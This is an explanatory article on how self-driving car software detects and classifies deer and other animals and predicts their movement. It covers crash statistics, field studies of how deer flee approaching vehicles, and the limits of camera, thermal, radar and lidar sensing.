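# How self-driving cars classify deer and other animals and predict their movement

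## Why animals are a rare-event problem for a self-driving car

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car using readings from cameras, radar and other sensors. Most of that software learns from examples, mainly recordings of past driving with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists labeled. Deer, moose, dogs and other animals also get onto the road, but they appear in those recordings far less often.

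Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h at night on an unlit country road, and a deer is standing 100 m ahead, 3 m to the right of the lane. At 25 m per second, the car will draw level with the deer in four seconds. On dry asphalt, with a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 45 m to stop, plus 25 m for each second before the brakes act. The software therefore has a little over two seconds to detect the deer and apply the brakes if the car is to stop in time. If it brakes later than that and the deer has stepped into the lane, the car will hit the deer, though at a lower speed.

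In a conventional design, the software handles this in four steps. Detection finds an object and its position, such as something upright 100 m ahead and 3 m right of the lane. Classification assigns the object to a category such as vehicle, pedestrian or animal. If it fits none of the categories in the training data, it stays an unknown object. Trajectory forecasting predicts the object's positions over the next few seconds, which for a deer might be on the verge, in the lane or back in the trees. Finally, the software decides whether to brake by weighing the forecast against the risk of braking hard with traffic behind.

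Each step depends on the one before. If the classifier mistakes a deer for a mailbox, the car will predict that the deer will stay where it is.

An end-to-end model does the same job without the separate steps. A single neural network takes in the sensor readings and puts out steering and braking commands, or the path the car should follow. Its developers train it largely on recordings of how people drove, and they don't have to define a "deer" class. If the drivers in the recordings slowed down for animals on the verge, the network can learn to do the same. However, its failures are harder to diagnose. When such a car hits a deer, engineers cannot easily tell whether the network missed the animal, confused it with a bush or predicted that it would stand still. For this reason, some developers make their networks produce object labels and forecasts as well, so the two designs overlap. An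 end-to-end model needs examples as much as the four-step kind does. If few deer appear in its training data, it has had little chance to learn how drivers respond to them.

### Scores for each step

The usual score for detection and classification is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is calculated separately for each class. A detector assigns a confidence to each detection, and the scoring program goes through the detections from most to least confident. At each step it computes the precision (the share of detections so far that are right) and the recall (the share of the real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, though benchmarks differ in how they draw the curve.

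Suppose a test set contains four deer, and the detector's four detections are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 at the first deer, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth deer, which adds 0, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale. If a fifth detection had caught the last deer, AP would have been 89. Finding one more animal raises AP by 20 points in a test set this small, which is a good reason to be careful with the AP of any class with few examples.

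Two scores, both in metres, measure a forecast's error. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and true positions, averaged over the whole forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the end. Suppose the software predicts that a deer will stay put, but the deer walks towards the road, and the prediction is off by 0.5 m after one second, 1.5 m after two and 4 m after three. The ADE is 2 m and the FDE is 4 m. Neither score looks alarming, but the deer started 3 m from the lane and is now 1 m inside it. If it had walked the same distances along the verge, parallel to the road, the scores would have been the same even though the error was harmless.

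The car uses time to collision (TTC) when deciding whether to brake. TTC is the distance to the animal divided by the car's speed, here 100 m divided by 25 m/s, or four seconds. This simple version ignores the animal's own movement, so it gives the time until the car reaches the animal's position along the road and falls to zero even for a deer that never leaves the grass.

A rare event is a kind of situation or object that appears so seldom in driving data that a model has few examples to learn from, such as a deer stepping out at night. Engineers also call these events the "long tail", because a few common kinds of situation, such as a car slowing for a red light, make up nearly all the recordings, and a very large number of other kinds make up the rest. A situation that is rare in the data can still hurt a lot of people.

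### The national toll

According to Potter, in *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year*, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research body set up by the US motoring association AAA, reported in October 2026 that animal crashes averaged 353,800 a year from 2020 to 2024, with 49,725 injuries and 277 deaths a year. The figures cover police-reported crashes and come from federal crash databases. They are close to an earlier estimate for 2017, which the AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) gives as 350,000 crashes, 42,000 injuries and 300 deaths.

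Reported crashes with animals rose from 303,303 in 2020 to 400,948 in 2024, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. registra más de 350,000 choques con animales al año* (2026). Part of the increase may be because Americans drove less in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

The crashes are also concentrated in certain seasons, places and times of day. Potter reports that over 40% of them happen between September and December, when deer breed and move about more. According to La Opinión, October and November account for 32% of animal crashes but only 18% of all crashes. It also reports that 62% of animal crashes happen in rural areas, about 70% in darkness or at dawn or dusk, and half in the Midwest. Michigan recorded more than 58,000 deer crashes in each of 2024 and 2025, about 80% of them on two-lane roads, according to CBS News' *About 41% of Michigan's deer crashes happen from October through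 December*. If the state and federal counts are comparable, that is roughly one in seven of the national total.

Motorcyclists account for 47% of deaths in animal-related crashes, or about 130 a year. CoastTV's *AAA research finds motorcyclists account for half of all animal-related crash deaths* reports that nearly 80% of the motorcyclist deaths involved a direct impact with the animal, compared with 19% of deaths among people in cars. Most people who die in cars in these crashes therefore die from something else, such as hitting a tree or rolling over, often after a swerve.

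The AAA Foundation's figure was meant to include crashes in which a driver tried to avoid an animal as well as those in which the vehicle struck one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, gives a lower figure of 210 deaths from collisions with animals in 2024, according to Campus Insights Media's *November is peak deer-collision season*. The AAA Foundation's broader definition probably explains much of the difference, although its figure is a five-year average and the Institute's covers a single year.

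### Why insurers count more

State Farm (2025), a large US insurer, estimated that there were 1.7 million animal-collision claims across the industry between July 2024 and June 2025. Its estimate for the following twelve months fell to just over 1.6 million, according to CollisionWeek's *State Farm Paid $1.9 Billion in Animal Collision Claims* (2026). That is four to five times the police figure.

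Some of the gap between insurance claims and police-reported crashes comes from claims that don't involve collisions, such as those for rodents chewing through a parked car's wiring. State Farm lists rodents as the third most common category of animal, behind deer and "unknown" and ahead of dogs and raccoons. But rodents can't be the main explanation, because deer alone account for more than 1.1 million of the 1.7 million claims, and that is still three times the number of police-reported crashes with animals of every kind.

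Most of the gap must come from drivers who never call the police. A driver who has killed a deer and broken a headlight has a reason to call the insurer but often no reason to call anyone else. Connecticut officials estimated that drivers there struck more than 4,000 deer in 2017 and that most of the strikes went unreported, according to Connecticut Public's *New England Motorists Warned To Be On The Lookout For Deer* (2019). According to La Opinión, the AAA Foundation's study includes a similar warning about its own count.

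However, the insurers' animal count leaves out a kind of crash that the AAA Foundation set out to include. In the US, comprehensive cover pays for damage from contact with an animal, but a driver who swerves to avoid one and hits a guardrail claims under collision cover, as Money Talks News' *State Farm Paid $1.9 Billion on Animal Collisions* explains. Each count therefore includes crashes that the other leaves out.

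One widely repeated estimate is higher than both. CNN's *Forget sharks and bears* cites a November 2022 journal article for about 2.1 million deer collisions a year, with 59,000 injuries and 440 deaths. Unreported collisions could explain the higher collision count, but they do not explain the deaths well, because few fatal crashes go unreported. The federal figure of 277 deaths seems more reliable.

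For a self-driving car, the insurers' deer figure is probably a better guide to how often a car hits a deer, while the police figure is probably a better guide to how often the collision is serious.

### Miles per crash

Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Table VM-1* (2026). Dividing that by 353,800 police-reported animal crashes gives one crash for every 9.3 million miles (15 million km). The average US vehicle covers 11,071 miles a year, so at that rate it would have one such crash about every 840 years.

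The answer varies by a factor of six depending on the count. Every row below uses 2024 mileage, so rows for other periods are approximate.

| Event in the US | Number per year | Miles driven per event |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported animal crash, average 2020–2024 | 353,800 | 9.3 million |
| Police-reported animal crash, 2024 | 400,948 | 8.2 million |
| Deer claim, 2024–25 (State Farm) | over 1.1 million | 3.0 million |
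| Animal claim of any kind, 2025–26 (CollisionWeek) | 1.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Deer collision, reported or not (CNN) | 2.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Injury in an animal crash | 49,725 | 66 million |
| Death in an animal crash | 277 | 11.9 billion |

Animal strikes are rare for any one car, even in peak season. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) found that November animal-strike claims in the decade to 2023 ranged from 13 per 1,000 insured vehicle years, in the two lowest years, to about 10% more in the highest. At average mileage, 13 per 1,000 is about one claim every 850,000 miles.

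A fleet of 100 test cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would drive 5 million miles a year and could expect about half a reported animal crash in that distance. If crashes occur independently at the national rate, the probability of recording none in M million miles is exp(−M/9.3), or 58% for this fleet over a year. The fleet would need to drive about 28 million miles for a 95% chance of recording at least one.

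That assumes the fleet drives where the average American does. Rural roads carry about 1.02 trillion of the miles driven each year and account for 62% of animal crashes. If both sources draw the line between rural and urban in about the same place, that is one animal crash per 4.7 million rural miles, compared with one per 17 million urban miles. States differ even more. State Farm estimated a driver's yearly odds of an animal claim at 1 in 40 in West Virginia, 1 in 577 in Arizona and 1 in 966 in Nevada. A company that tests in Phoenix or Las Vegas could drive for a long time without learning much about deer.

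A carmaker that can draw on a million customers' cars has a different problem, which is finding the animal crashes among all their driving. At average mileage, those cars cover 11 billion miles a year and have close to 1,200 reported animal crashes. At ten seconds each, recordings of all those crashes would total a little over three hours, among hundreds of millions of hours of ordinary driving.

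### Encounters that end without a crash

A model can also learn from encounters that don't end in a crash, such as when a deer stands on the verge while the car goes by or crosses well before the car arrives. These encounters must far outnumber crashes, but they are missing from the national figures because drivers have no reason to report them to the police or an insurer.

The number of animal encounters a fleet records depends heavily on how many occur for each reported crash. If one encounter in 100 ended in a reported crash, a car would meet an animal about every 93,000 miles, and the 100-car fleet would record about 54 encounters a year. At one in 1,000, the fleet would record about 540. Both ratios are guesses, and crash counts are not enough to determine which is closer to the truth. The fleet would collect many more images than encounters, but the extra images help less than their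 number suggests, because those from one encounter show the same animal on the same road in the same light. A camera that takes ten pictures a second, for example, gets 40 pictures of a deer that is in view for four seconds.

More encounters would help most with the first two steps, since a deer that stays on the grass looks much like one that is about to leave it. They would help less with forecasting. If nearly all the recorded deer stay off the road while the car passes, a model that always predicts "stays off the road" will score well but be wrong about the few that step out.

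## How deer and other animals respond to an approaching vehicle

A deer's reaction to an approaching car partly determines whether it steps into the road. It may run for the woods, run across the road, stand still or carry on eating. Biologists have measured how often each reaction happens, mostly by driving trucks at animals beside the road.

The main measure in studies of these responses is the flight-initiation distance (FID), which is how far away the vehicle is when the animal starts to flee. Dividing the FID by the vehicle's speed gives the time left before a collision. For example, an FID of 50 m leaves two seconds if the car is travelling at 25 m/s.

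### Noticing, judging and evading

Lima, Blackwell and colleagues (2015), in *Animal reactions to oncoming vehicles*, reviewed what biologists knew about how animals respond to vehicles that might hit them. To avoid a collision, an animal has to notice the vehicle, judge it to be a threat and get out of its way. It can fail at any of these stages, but it can recover from a failure if there is time. For example, a deer that ignores a car 200 m away may still take fright at 60 m.

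Most mammals should notice a car easily, since cars are large and noisy. Many animals also have looming detectors, parts of the nervous system that respond to an object coming straight at the animal. The object's image in the eye grows slowly at first and then very fast. A car 2 m wide takes up about 1.1° of the animal's view at 100 m, 2.3° at 50 m and 4.6° at 25 m. If the car is moving at 25 m/s, its image grows by only 0.3° a second at 100 m, but by 4.6° a second at 25 m, when the car is one second away.

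In principle, an animal can work out the time to collision from the angle the car takes up in its view and how fast that angle grows. For a car of width w at distance d and speed v, the angle is roughly w/d and its rate of growth is wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time to collision, so the animal doesn't need to know the distance or the speed. But if the animal instead flees once the angle grows faster than some fixed rate r, its FID is √(wv/r). Doubling the car's speed then raises the FID by only 41%, and the time to collision when the animal flees falls by 29%. Lima and colleagues suspect that fast vehicles overwhelm animals' looming detectors, which evolved to deal with slower objects.

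According to the review, many collisions may happen because the animal doesn't judge the car to be a threat until too late. Most animals near roads see cars every day without being harmed, so they probably habituate, meaning that they stop reacting to cars. Several studies in the review found that animals flee sooner from a person on foot than from a vehicle, and a few suggest that they tolerate vehicles on established roads better than vehicles in unusual places. Habituation may not be the whole explanation, because the boldest animals may be the ones that live near roads in the first place.

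A car also doesn't look much like a predator. Chamois, a kind of mountain goat-antelope, run for the forest when they see a silent paraglider, as they do when they see an eagle, but they barely respond to loud, low-flying jets. For these animals, looking like a predator seems to matter more than making noise.

A frightened animal defends itself against a vehicle as it would against a predator. Fleeing works against both if the animal runs out of the vehicle's path. Freezing can hide an animal from a predator that looks for movement, but it leaves a deer standing in the road. Lima and colleagues think deer freeze partly to avoid detection and partly to assess the situation. They also found very little research on how deer behave in front of moving cars, although deer-vehicle collisions are among the most common and costly collisions with animals.

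### Sixty-three approaches to deer in Ohio

*White-Tailed Deer Response to Vehicle Approach* (Blackwell, Seamans and DeVault, 2014) reports one of the few experiments on how animals respond to an approaching vehicle. Over a year, the researchers drove a pickup truck at wild deer in the dark at a fenced NASA site in Ohio, where deer came and went through gaps under the fence.

The driver cruised at about 20 km/h with the headlights on high beam while an observer watched a thermal camera. When they found deer standing within about 5 m of the road, the observer dropped a marker out of the window and the driver accelerated to a top speed between 20 and 90 km/h. The observer dropped another marker when a deer began to flee. The team then measured the distances with a laser rangefinder. They made 67 approaches and analysed 63 of them, with a median start distance of 193 m.

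The median flight initiation distance (FID) was 69 m, or 40% of the start distance, and the median time to collision was 4.6 seconds. The longest FID was 368 m, but in ten approaches the deer had not reacted by the time the truck drew level. Deer crossed in front of the truck in 23 approaches (37%). In eight of those, the deer had been standing between the road and a fence, so their cover was across the road.

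Blackwell and colleagues found that neither the truck's speed nor its start distance had a significant effect on flight initiation distance (FID) or time to collision. These two factors and the deer's distance from cover also had no significant effect on whether deer crossed. Deer that fled early were about as likely to cross as deer that fled late.

However, speed must affect FID, time to collision or both, because FID is time to collision multiplied by speed. If deer flee when the vehicle is 69 m away, whatever its speed, they have 6.2 seconds left at 40 km/h but 2.8 seconds at 90 km/h. The most likely reason the study found neither effect is that the responses varied too much for a trend to show in 63 approaches. The median of 4.6 seconds therefore describes the mixture of speeds the team drove, and it overstates the time left when a car is travelling at 90 km/h.

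The results also come from a single herd. Hunters had shot deer at the site every autumn and winter for 15 years, occasionally from parked vehicles, which could have made these deer warier of trucks than deer elsewhere. FIDs were similar before and after that year's hunts, but only ten approaches took place after the hunts. Mown strips about 30 m wide lined most of the roads, so the deer had a clearer view than they would on a wooded road. The team left out fawns and females with fawns, and drove only in dry, clear weather. Their truck accelerated towards the deer, whereas most cars arrive at a steady speed.

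### How much time a fleeing deer leaves

Blackwell and colleagues suggested a way for road planners to estimate the time to collision on a stretch of road. More than three-quarters of the deer in the experiment had begun to flee by the time the truck had covered 80% of the start distance. For an example road where the deer and the driver can see each other from 90 m and the car is travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s), they divided 80% of that distance, 72 m, by the car's speed to get a time to collision of 2.9 seconds.

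But 2.9 seconds is how long the car takes to drive those first 72 m. The paper defines time to collision using the distance still left. After 72 m, only 18 m remain, so the time to collision is 0.7 seconds.

The experiment's results also rule out the longer figure of 2.9 seconds. To leave that much time, a deer would have to flee with 80% of the distance still to go, but deer fled with at least half of it to go in only 46% of approaches. The correct figure is 0.7 seconds, though nearly a quarter of deer would leave less time than that or not move at all. A deer that fled at the median point, with 40% of the distance to go, would leave 36 m, or 1.4 seconds.

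The median FID of 69 m seems to give only limited support to the paper's figure. A car at 90 km/h covers that distance in 2.8 seconds, but half the deer fled when the truck was closer than 69 m, and the truck usually started from much more than 90 m away.

The mistake would be dangerous for a self-driving car. With 2.9 seconds, the car could wait for the deer to move and still slow down a lot before reaching it. With 0.7 seconds, it could hardly slow down at all, so it would have to start braking while the deer was still standing beside the road.

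### A second herd and different lights

*Integrating Wildlife Behavior, Driver Behavior, and Vehicle Lighting During Nighttime Encounters*, a 2025 dissertation by Pakula, reports a larger experiment on wild deer. Researchers drove a 75 km route through the Savannah River Site, a mostly forested federal site in South Carolina, on 95 nights. They approached animals at a steady speed, usually between 60 and 89 km/h, and compared halogen headlights with LEDs. They also tested a lightbar that lit the front of the truck so that an animal could see the vehicle as well as its headlights, which alone probably loom less at night than a whole truck does.

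The researchers met 156 groups of deer in which every animal was within 10 m of the truck's path. In 112 of those groups (72%), all the deer fled. With the lightbar off, the estimated chance that a whole group would flee fell from 86% at 60 km/h to 55% at 90 km/h. With the lightbar on, it rose from 66% to 83% over the same speeds. (One passage of the dissertation swaps the two figures for 60 km/h, but its odds ratios and discussion match only the order given here.) Speed therefore seems to affect whether deer flee at all, an effect that the smaller Ohio experiment could easily have missed.

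Among the groups that fled, neither speed nor lighting had a detectable effect on the FID, and the Ohio deer didn't flee earlier from a faster truck either. Pakula's estimate of the typical FID was 218 m, three times the Ohio figure, but the two aren't comparable because the South Carolina analysis excluded approaches that began less than 250 m away and groups in which any deer didn't flee. The Ohio team counted deer that didn't react as having an FID of zero.

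The deer's position and group size did affect the FID in South Carolina. It fell by about 13 m for every metre that deer stood farther from the truck's path, and rose by 3.5 m for every metre farther from cover and by about 17 m for each additional deer in the group. These results fit anti-predator behaviour, since an animal is in more danger when the threat comes straight at it and cover is far away.

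In South Carolina, a deer entered the road in front of the truck in only 28 of 258 groups (11%), compared with 37% in Ohio. DeVault and colleagues later recorded 42% at the same Ohio site, so the high rate there was not limited to one year. Pakula suggests that the surroundings matter more than the headlights. The Ohio site has more open grass, while deer in South Carolina often had cover on both sides of the road. The South Carolina count also included deer standing farther from the road, which were less likely to enter it.

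Biologists had disagreed about whether LED headlights, which emit more of the blue light that deer's eyes are sensitive to, would help deer see a vehicle or overwhelm them. In a South Carolina study, the odds that a deer would enter the road were about twice as high with LEDs as with halogen headlights, though the deer usually entered while the truck was still far away. This evidence is weak because the researchers used halogens in 2021–22 and LEDs in 2024–25, so other changes between those years could have contributed.

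Noise could matter too. According to Lima and colleagues, several researchers have argued that quieter modern jets are more likely to hit birds than older, louder aircraft. An electric car might similarly give a deer less warning than a petrol car, although at highway speeds much of a car's noise comes from its tyres.

An automated car with an ordinary body should look and sound like any other car, but it may drive differently. The Ohio team did not slow down until its truck had passed the deer, and the South Carolina team braked only after the animals had fled or when the truck was about 40 m away. Pakula warns that sudden braking could startle a standing deer into the road, and Lima and colleagues expect animals to react more strongly to vehicles that behave oddly. Deer might therefore respond differently to a car that brakes early for every deer than they did in the experiments.

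### Whether animals allow for speed

Researchers use three rules, called margins of safety, to describe how an animal's flight initiation distance (FID) changes with the speed of a threat (Guenin et al., 2024, *Inefficacy of mallard flight responses to approaching vehicles*). An animal with a temporal margin of safety always flees when the threat is the same amount of time away, so its FID grows in proportion to the threat's speed. With a spatial margin, it flees at the same distance whatever the speed. With a delayed margin, it lets a faster threat come closer, perhaps because it was busy with something else.

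The table shows what each rule would mean for an animal that flees when a car travelling at 45 km/h is 50 m away. The distances are made up. Researchers have reported each rule in the animals named, though not always in response to cars.

| Margin of safety | FID at 45 km/h | FID at 90 km/h | Time left at 90 km/h | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 50 m | 100 m | 4 s | Thomson's gazelles |
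| Spatial | 50 m | 50 m | 2 s | Woodchucks, brown-headed cowbirds |
| Delayed | 50 m | 30 m | 1.2 s | Mallards |

Fleeing when a vehicle is a certain time away, rather than a certain distance, is the only rule that works well against fast cars. Cowbirds instead flee when a vehicle is about 28 m away, whatever its speed, which leaves them 0.8 seconds at 120 km/h.

Biologists disagree about which rule deer follow. Pakula thinks they may use a spatial margin, while Guenin et al. list white-tailed deer among the animals whose FIDs vary too erratically to fit any of the three rules. Either way, deer have less time to escape a faster car.

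Guenin et al. released farm-raised mallards one at a time onto an unused road and drove a truck toward each at 40 or 60 km/h. The average flight initiation distance (FID), adjusted for other factors, was 83 m at 40 km/h and 30 m at 60 km/h. They believe this is the first delayed margin of safety found in a bird, meaning that the ducks let the faster truck get closer before they fled. But the speed effect comes from only 34 ducks, and the statistical model of FID as a whole was not statistically significant. The ducks had also just come out of a dark carrier onto an unfamiliar road, which may have distracted or confused them.

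Fleeing early isn't always safer. Lee, Croft and Ramp compared four species of macropod, the family that includes kangaroos and wallabies. According to a summary by Blackwell and colleagues, the species with the shortest average flight initiation distance (FID) had the fewest collisions, and those with the longest had more. Species that fled a shorter distance also had fewer collisions. This may be because a long, early dash is more likely to take the animal across the road. However, four species is a small sample, and they may differ in other ways, such as how much time they spend near roads. The study also found that the animals were more likely to flee from slower vehicles, perhaps because a slow approach resembles stalking.

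Lunn, Blackwell and colleagues, in *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses*, tested whether eight models of how animals escape from predators could predict how far away a vehicle would be when a bird fled. Five of the models could produce a distance, and the researchers could test only three of those for sensitivity to the vehicle's speed.

In one of the three, the "flush early and avoid the rush" hypothesis, an animal flees soon after it notices a threat, to save itself the effort of watching it. This model was the most sensitive to speed for birds with a spatial or temporal margin of safety. The second, based on looming, was somewhat sensitive to speed for birds with a delayed margin. The third, in which the animal updates its estimate of the danger as the threat approaches, was sensitive to speed only for birds heavier than 1 kg. No single model covered all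 three margins, and Lunn and colleagues recommend building new ones for fast vehicles.

Anti-predator theory helps explain why a deer freezes, runs for cover or flees sooner from a direct approach. It can't yet reliably predict the distance at which a particular animal will flee from a car at 90 km/h. Lunn and colleagues also worked with data on birds, so it is unknown how well their models would work for deer.

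### Groups, the rut and time of day

Deer often follow each other across a road after one panics, and according to Lima and colleagues, vehicles often hit the followers. Staying with the group is a good defence against a predator, which may explain the habit. The researchers base their account largely on what drivers commonly see, and they call for proper studies. If they are right, a car that has just missed one deer should be ready for another.

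The best figures on group size come from the wild pigs that Pakula also recorded. An encounter counted as high danger if at least one pig was still in the road, or fled near the truck's path, when a human driver no longer had room to stop. At 90 km/h, the estimated chance of such an encounter was 25% for a single pig, 49% for a group of five and 78% for a group of ten. Some increase is inevitable, because more pigs could do something dangerous. But if each pig independently had a 25% chance, the figure would be 76% (1 − 0.75⁵) for five pigs and 94% for ten. The lower estimates suggest that pigs in the same group tend to react alike.

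Animal crashes may peak in autumn because deer move about more during the rut, their breeding season, or because deer preoccupied with mating pay less attention to cars. Lima and colleagues note that people often cite distraction as a cause but that nobody has tested it rigorously.

The Ohio experiment doesn't establish whether deer respond differently to vehicles during the rut. Blackwell and colleagues report a median FID of 71 m in the rut, 95 m from May to August and 79 m from December to April, but the differences were not statistically significant and only 16 approaches took place during the rut. There is also an error somewhere in these figures, because all three medians are higher than the overall median of 69 m, which is impossible if they cover the same 63 approaches. Increased movement could explain the autumn peak without any change in how deer respond to cars.

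Several things could explain why most animal crashes happen in poor light. Deer are most active at dawn and dusk, when many people are commuting, and drivers see less well in poor light. Deer may also respond worse to cars at night, but the experiments in Ohio and South Carolina can't show this because they took place almost entirely after dark.

The mallard experiments compared day and night, with mixed results. Guenin et al. showed ducks videos of an approaching truck, and 68% tried to escape in daylight but only 32% at night. The ducks that reacted at night did so earlier than those in daylight. When the team drove a real truck at ducks, the time of day had no clear effect on whether they fled or how early.

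### One deer and many deer

Deer vary a great deal in how often they flee from an approaching vehicle, even in controlled conditions. Pakula tested 23 captive females by releasing them one at a time into a fenced runway 95 m long and driving an electric golf cart towards them at up to 28 km/h. Almost every deer faced the same eight combinations of lights. The deer fled in 90 of 174 trials, but some fled only once and others as many as seven times.

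In a statistical model, the identity of the deer accounted for about 27% of the variation in whether it fled, and the lighting for about 3%. The other 70% was unexplained. Individual deer seem to have stable temperaments, but a car can't detect whether an unfamiliar deer is bold or nervous, so it can't predict differences between deer any better than changes in the same deer from one night to the next.

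Measurements a car can make on the road help only a little in predicting how deer will respond. For wild deer in South Carolina, a model using the truck's speed, its starting distance and the lightbar explained about 9% of the variation in whether a whole group fled. Another model explained 39% of the variation in flight initiation distance (FID) among groups that did flee, but it used group size and how far the deer were from cover, which a car would have to estimate in the dark.

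Deer crashes cluster by season, hour and place, so their number is much easier to predict than how a single deer will respond to a car. A car's software can use the date, hour and road to estimate the chance of encountering deer, which is higher on a rural road in Michigan at dusk in November than in central Phoenix at noon in June. A high estimate could justify driving more slowly before any animal is in sight.

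Once a deer is in view, the season and time of day are weak predictors of what it will do next. A car could instead use the average rate at which deer step into the road, but that rate varies by place. Software that assumed the Ohio crossing rate of 37% would predict more than three times as many crossings as Pakula recorded in South Carolina.

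## Sensing an animal: cameras, thermal cameras, radar and lidar

The software can respond to a particular deer only after a sensor detects it. At 90 km/h on a dry road, the sensor must detect the deer at least 70 m away for the car to stop in time, assuming the brakes act one second later. Most self-driving cars have visible-light cameras, and many also have radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. A few cars also have thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects give off.

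### Visible-light cameras

A visible-light camera gives the most detail about what an object is. If a camera spreads 3,840 pixels across a 60° view, a deer 1.5 m long standing side-on at 100 m spans about 55 pixels. In daylight, that is probably enough for a neural network to pick out a head and legs.

At night the camera depends on the car's headlights. The light reaching the deer falls with the square of the distance, so a deer at 100 m is a quarter as bright in the image as one at 50 m, and it also covers a quarter as many pixels. Low beams make this worse because they point down at the road. Human drivers also struggle to spot deer and wild pigs at night, so in the University of Georgia's *Shedding light on night drives*, the biologist Travis DeVault recommends high beams whenever possible.

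Brown fur against brown grass also gives the camera little contrast. In 2024 a Tesla owner posted footage of his car driving into a deer standing in the road. He said that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and the car didn't brake. Sayan Mitra, an engineer interviewed for Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*, guessed that a small grey deer on grey asphalt, in line with the road markings, had produced a "feature-poor" image. He and another academic, William Riggs, also guessed that Tesla might not have trained the network on enough deer from that angle.

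A single camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to work it out from the image, for example from an object's apparent size or the point where it touches the road.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera needs no light, and a warm animal stands out against cold ground. Blackwell and colleagues report that a thermal camera on the roof of the Ohio truck easily showed deer up to about 800 m away, which gives 32 seconds of warning at 90 km/h. However, a person was watching the screen, the nights were clear, and the team sometimes had to stop the truck to tell whether a shape was a deer. Software would probably need the deer to be much closer.

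Other thermal systems have much shorter ranges. *Infrared Thermal Camera-Based Real-Time Identification and Tracking of Large Animals* describes a system that is meant to prevent animal collisions and can identify something the size of an adult person up to 305 m away. In *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles*, Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues (2025) put the effective range of their car-mounted system at about 30 m.

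Much of the difference comes from resolution. The camera in the 2025 study had 256 × 192 pixels. If its lens covered about 50°, a deer standing side-on would be 15 pixels long at 30 m and fewer than five at 100 m. A lens with a narrower view would put more pixels on a distant deer but miss more of the roadside. A University of Minnesota researcher developing a roadside system complained that car-mounted ones only detect animals straight ahead, according to Caltrans, California's transport department. The Ohio team avoided this problem by putting its camera on a mount that turned.

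Warm weather reduces the thermal contrast between a deer and its background. Fur insulates the deer, so the surface of its coat is much cooler than its body, and on a hot day sunlit rocks and asphalt can be as warm as the coat. The software in the University of Minnesota's *Thermal Imaging-based Driver Alert System with Real-time Mapping of Roadside Deer Locations* assumes that deer are brighter than their background. This is a poor assumption on a summer afternoon, though a fair one on an autumn night, when the risk of a crash is high.

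Thermal cameras also don't work through ordinary car windows, so they have to sit outside, exposed to dirt and rain.

### Radar

Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the time the echo takes to return. It also uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car. Radar works in the dark, but a deer's echo is weak and varies a lot.

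In 2014, researchers measured live white-tailed deer with a 76 GHz radar and a lidar for the Michigan Tech Research Institute's *Signature Study for Vehicle-Animal Collision Avoidance (VACA)*, a joint project with Toyota. The deer were standing, feeding, walking and running, alone and in groups. The researchers also measured calibration targets for comparison.

*Statistical Models of RADAR and LIDAR Returns from Deer* (Buller, Sherony and colleagues, 2016) reports the results as radar cross-sections. An object's radar cross-section is the cross-sectional area of a perfectly reflecting sphere that would return the same echo. For deer it ranged from 0.0001 m² to 10 m² (−40 to +10 dBsm), with an expected value near 0.04 m² (−14 dBsm). The dBsm scale is logarithmic, with 0 dBsm equal to 1 m².

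The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the maximum distance at which a radar can detect an object grows with the fourth root of the object's cross-section. A radar that can just detect a 10 m² object at 200 m would detect a deer with the expected cross-section of 0.04 m² at about 50 m, and a deer at the bottom of the cross-section range at only 11 m. The echo also changes as the deer moves, so a radar may detect the animal in one measurement and lose it in the next.

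Measuring speed with radar doesn't help much in separating a deer from the background. A deer standing on the verge is stationary, like a road sign. One crossing at right angles to the radar beam is hardly moving towards or away from the car, so its echo looks much like a stationary object's. Many driver-assistance systems give less weight to echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Popular Science notes that even when radar detects an animal, it can't reliably distinguish it from something like an old tyre.

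### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at night as by day. The lidar in the Michigan project used a 905 nm wavelength, just outside the visible range, and deer reflected it fairly well. Buller and colleagues put the strength of the returns between 0.3 and 1.0 on a normalized scale, with an expected value near 0.7.

The bigger limit is the number of points that land on the animal. This number falls with the square of the distance because the pulses spread out both horizontally and vertically. The table gives rough point counts for a lidar whose pulses are 0.1° apart horizontally and 0.2° apart vertically, excluding points on the head and legs.

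| Animal | Size of body | Points at 25 m | Points at 50 m | Points at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, side-on | 1.5 × 0.5 m | 197 | 49 | 12 |
| Deer, front-on | 0.45 × 0.5 m | 59 | 15 | 4 |
| Cat, side-on | 0.45 × 0.2 m | 24 | 6 | 1 or 2 |

Twelve points are enough to detect an object and measure its distance, but they give little information about what it is, and four points could come from either a deer or a post.

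The strength of the returns might also help identify an animal. In Smithsonian magazine's *Will Driverless Cars Mean Less Roadkill?*, Aaron Steinfeld, a robotics engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some sensors can distinguish hard surfaces from soft ones, and that cars would treat any large, soft object as a pedestrian. That would protect deer even if the car had no "deer" class. However, returns from the deer in the Michigan measurements covered most of the intensity scale, so a few returns are probably not enough to identify fur.

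### Outlines, cover and the area near the car

An animal's outline depends on which way it is facing. A deer seen from the front or back is less than a third as wide as the same deer from the side. In the earlier thermal camera example, a front-on deer at 30 m is only as many pixels wide as a side-on deer at 100 m. The deer that Puppala and colleagues' system missed were mostly facing away with no head or neck in view, or standing behind a lot of vegetation.

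None of these sensors can reliably detect an animal that is completely hidden. Puppala and colleagues write that thermal cameras can detect animals through moderate vegetation, but leaves block body heat, so the camera must be recording the parts of the animal visible through gaps. In two of their examples, the software detected a fully visible deer with 82% confidence and a partly hidden one at a similar distance with 72%.

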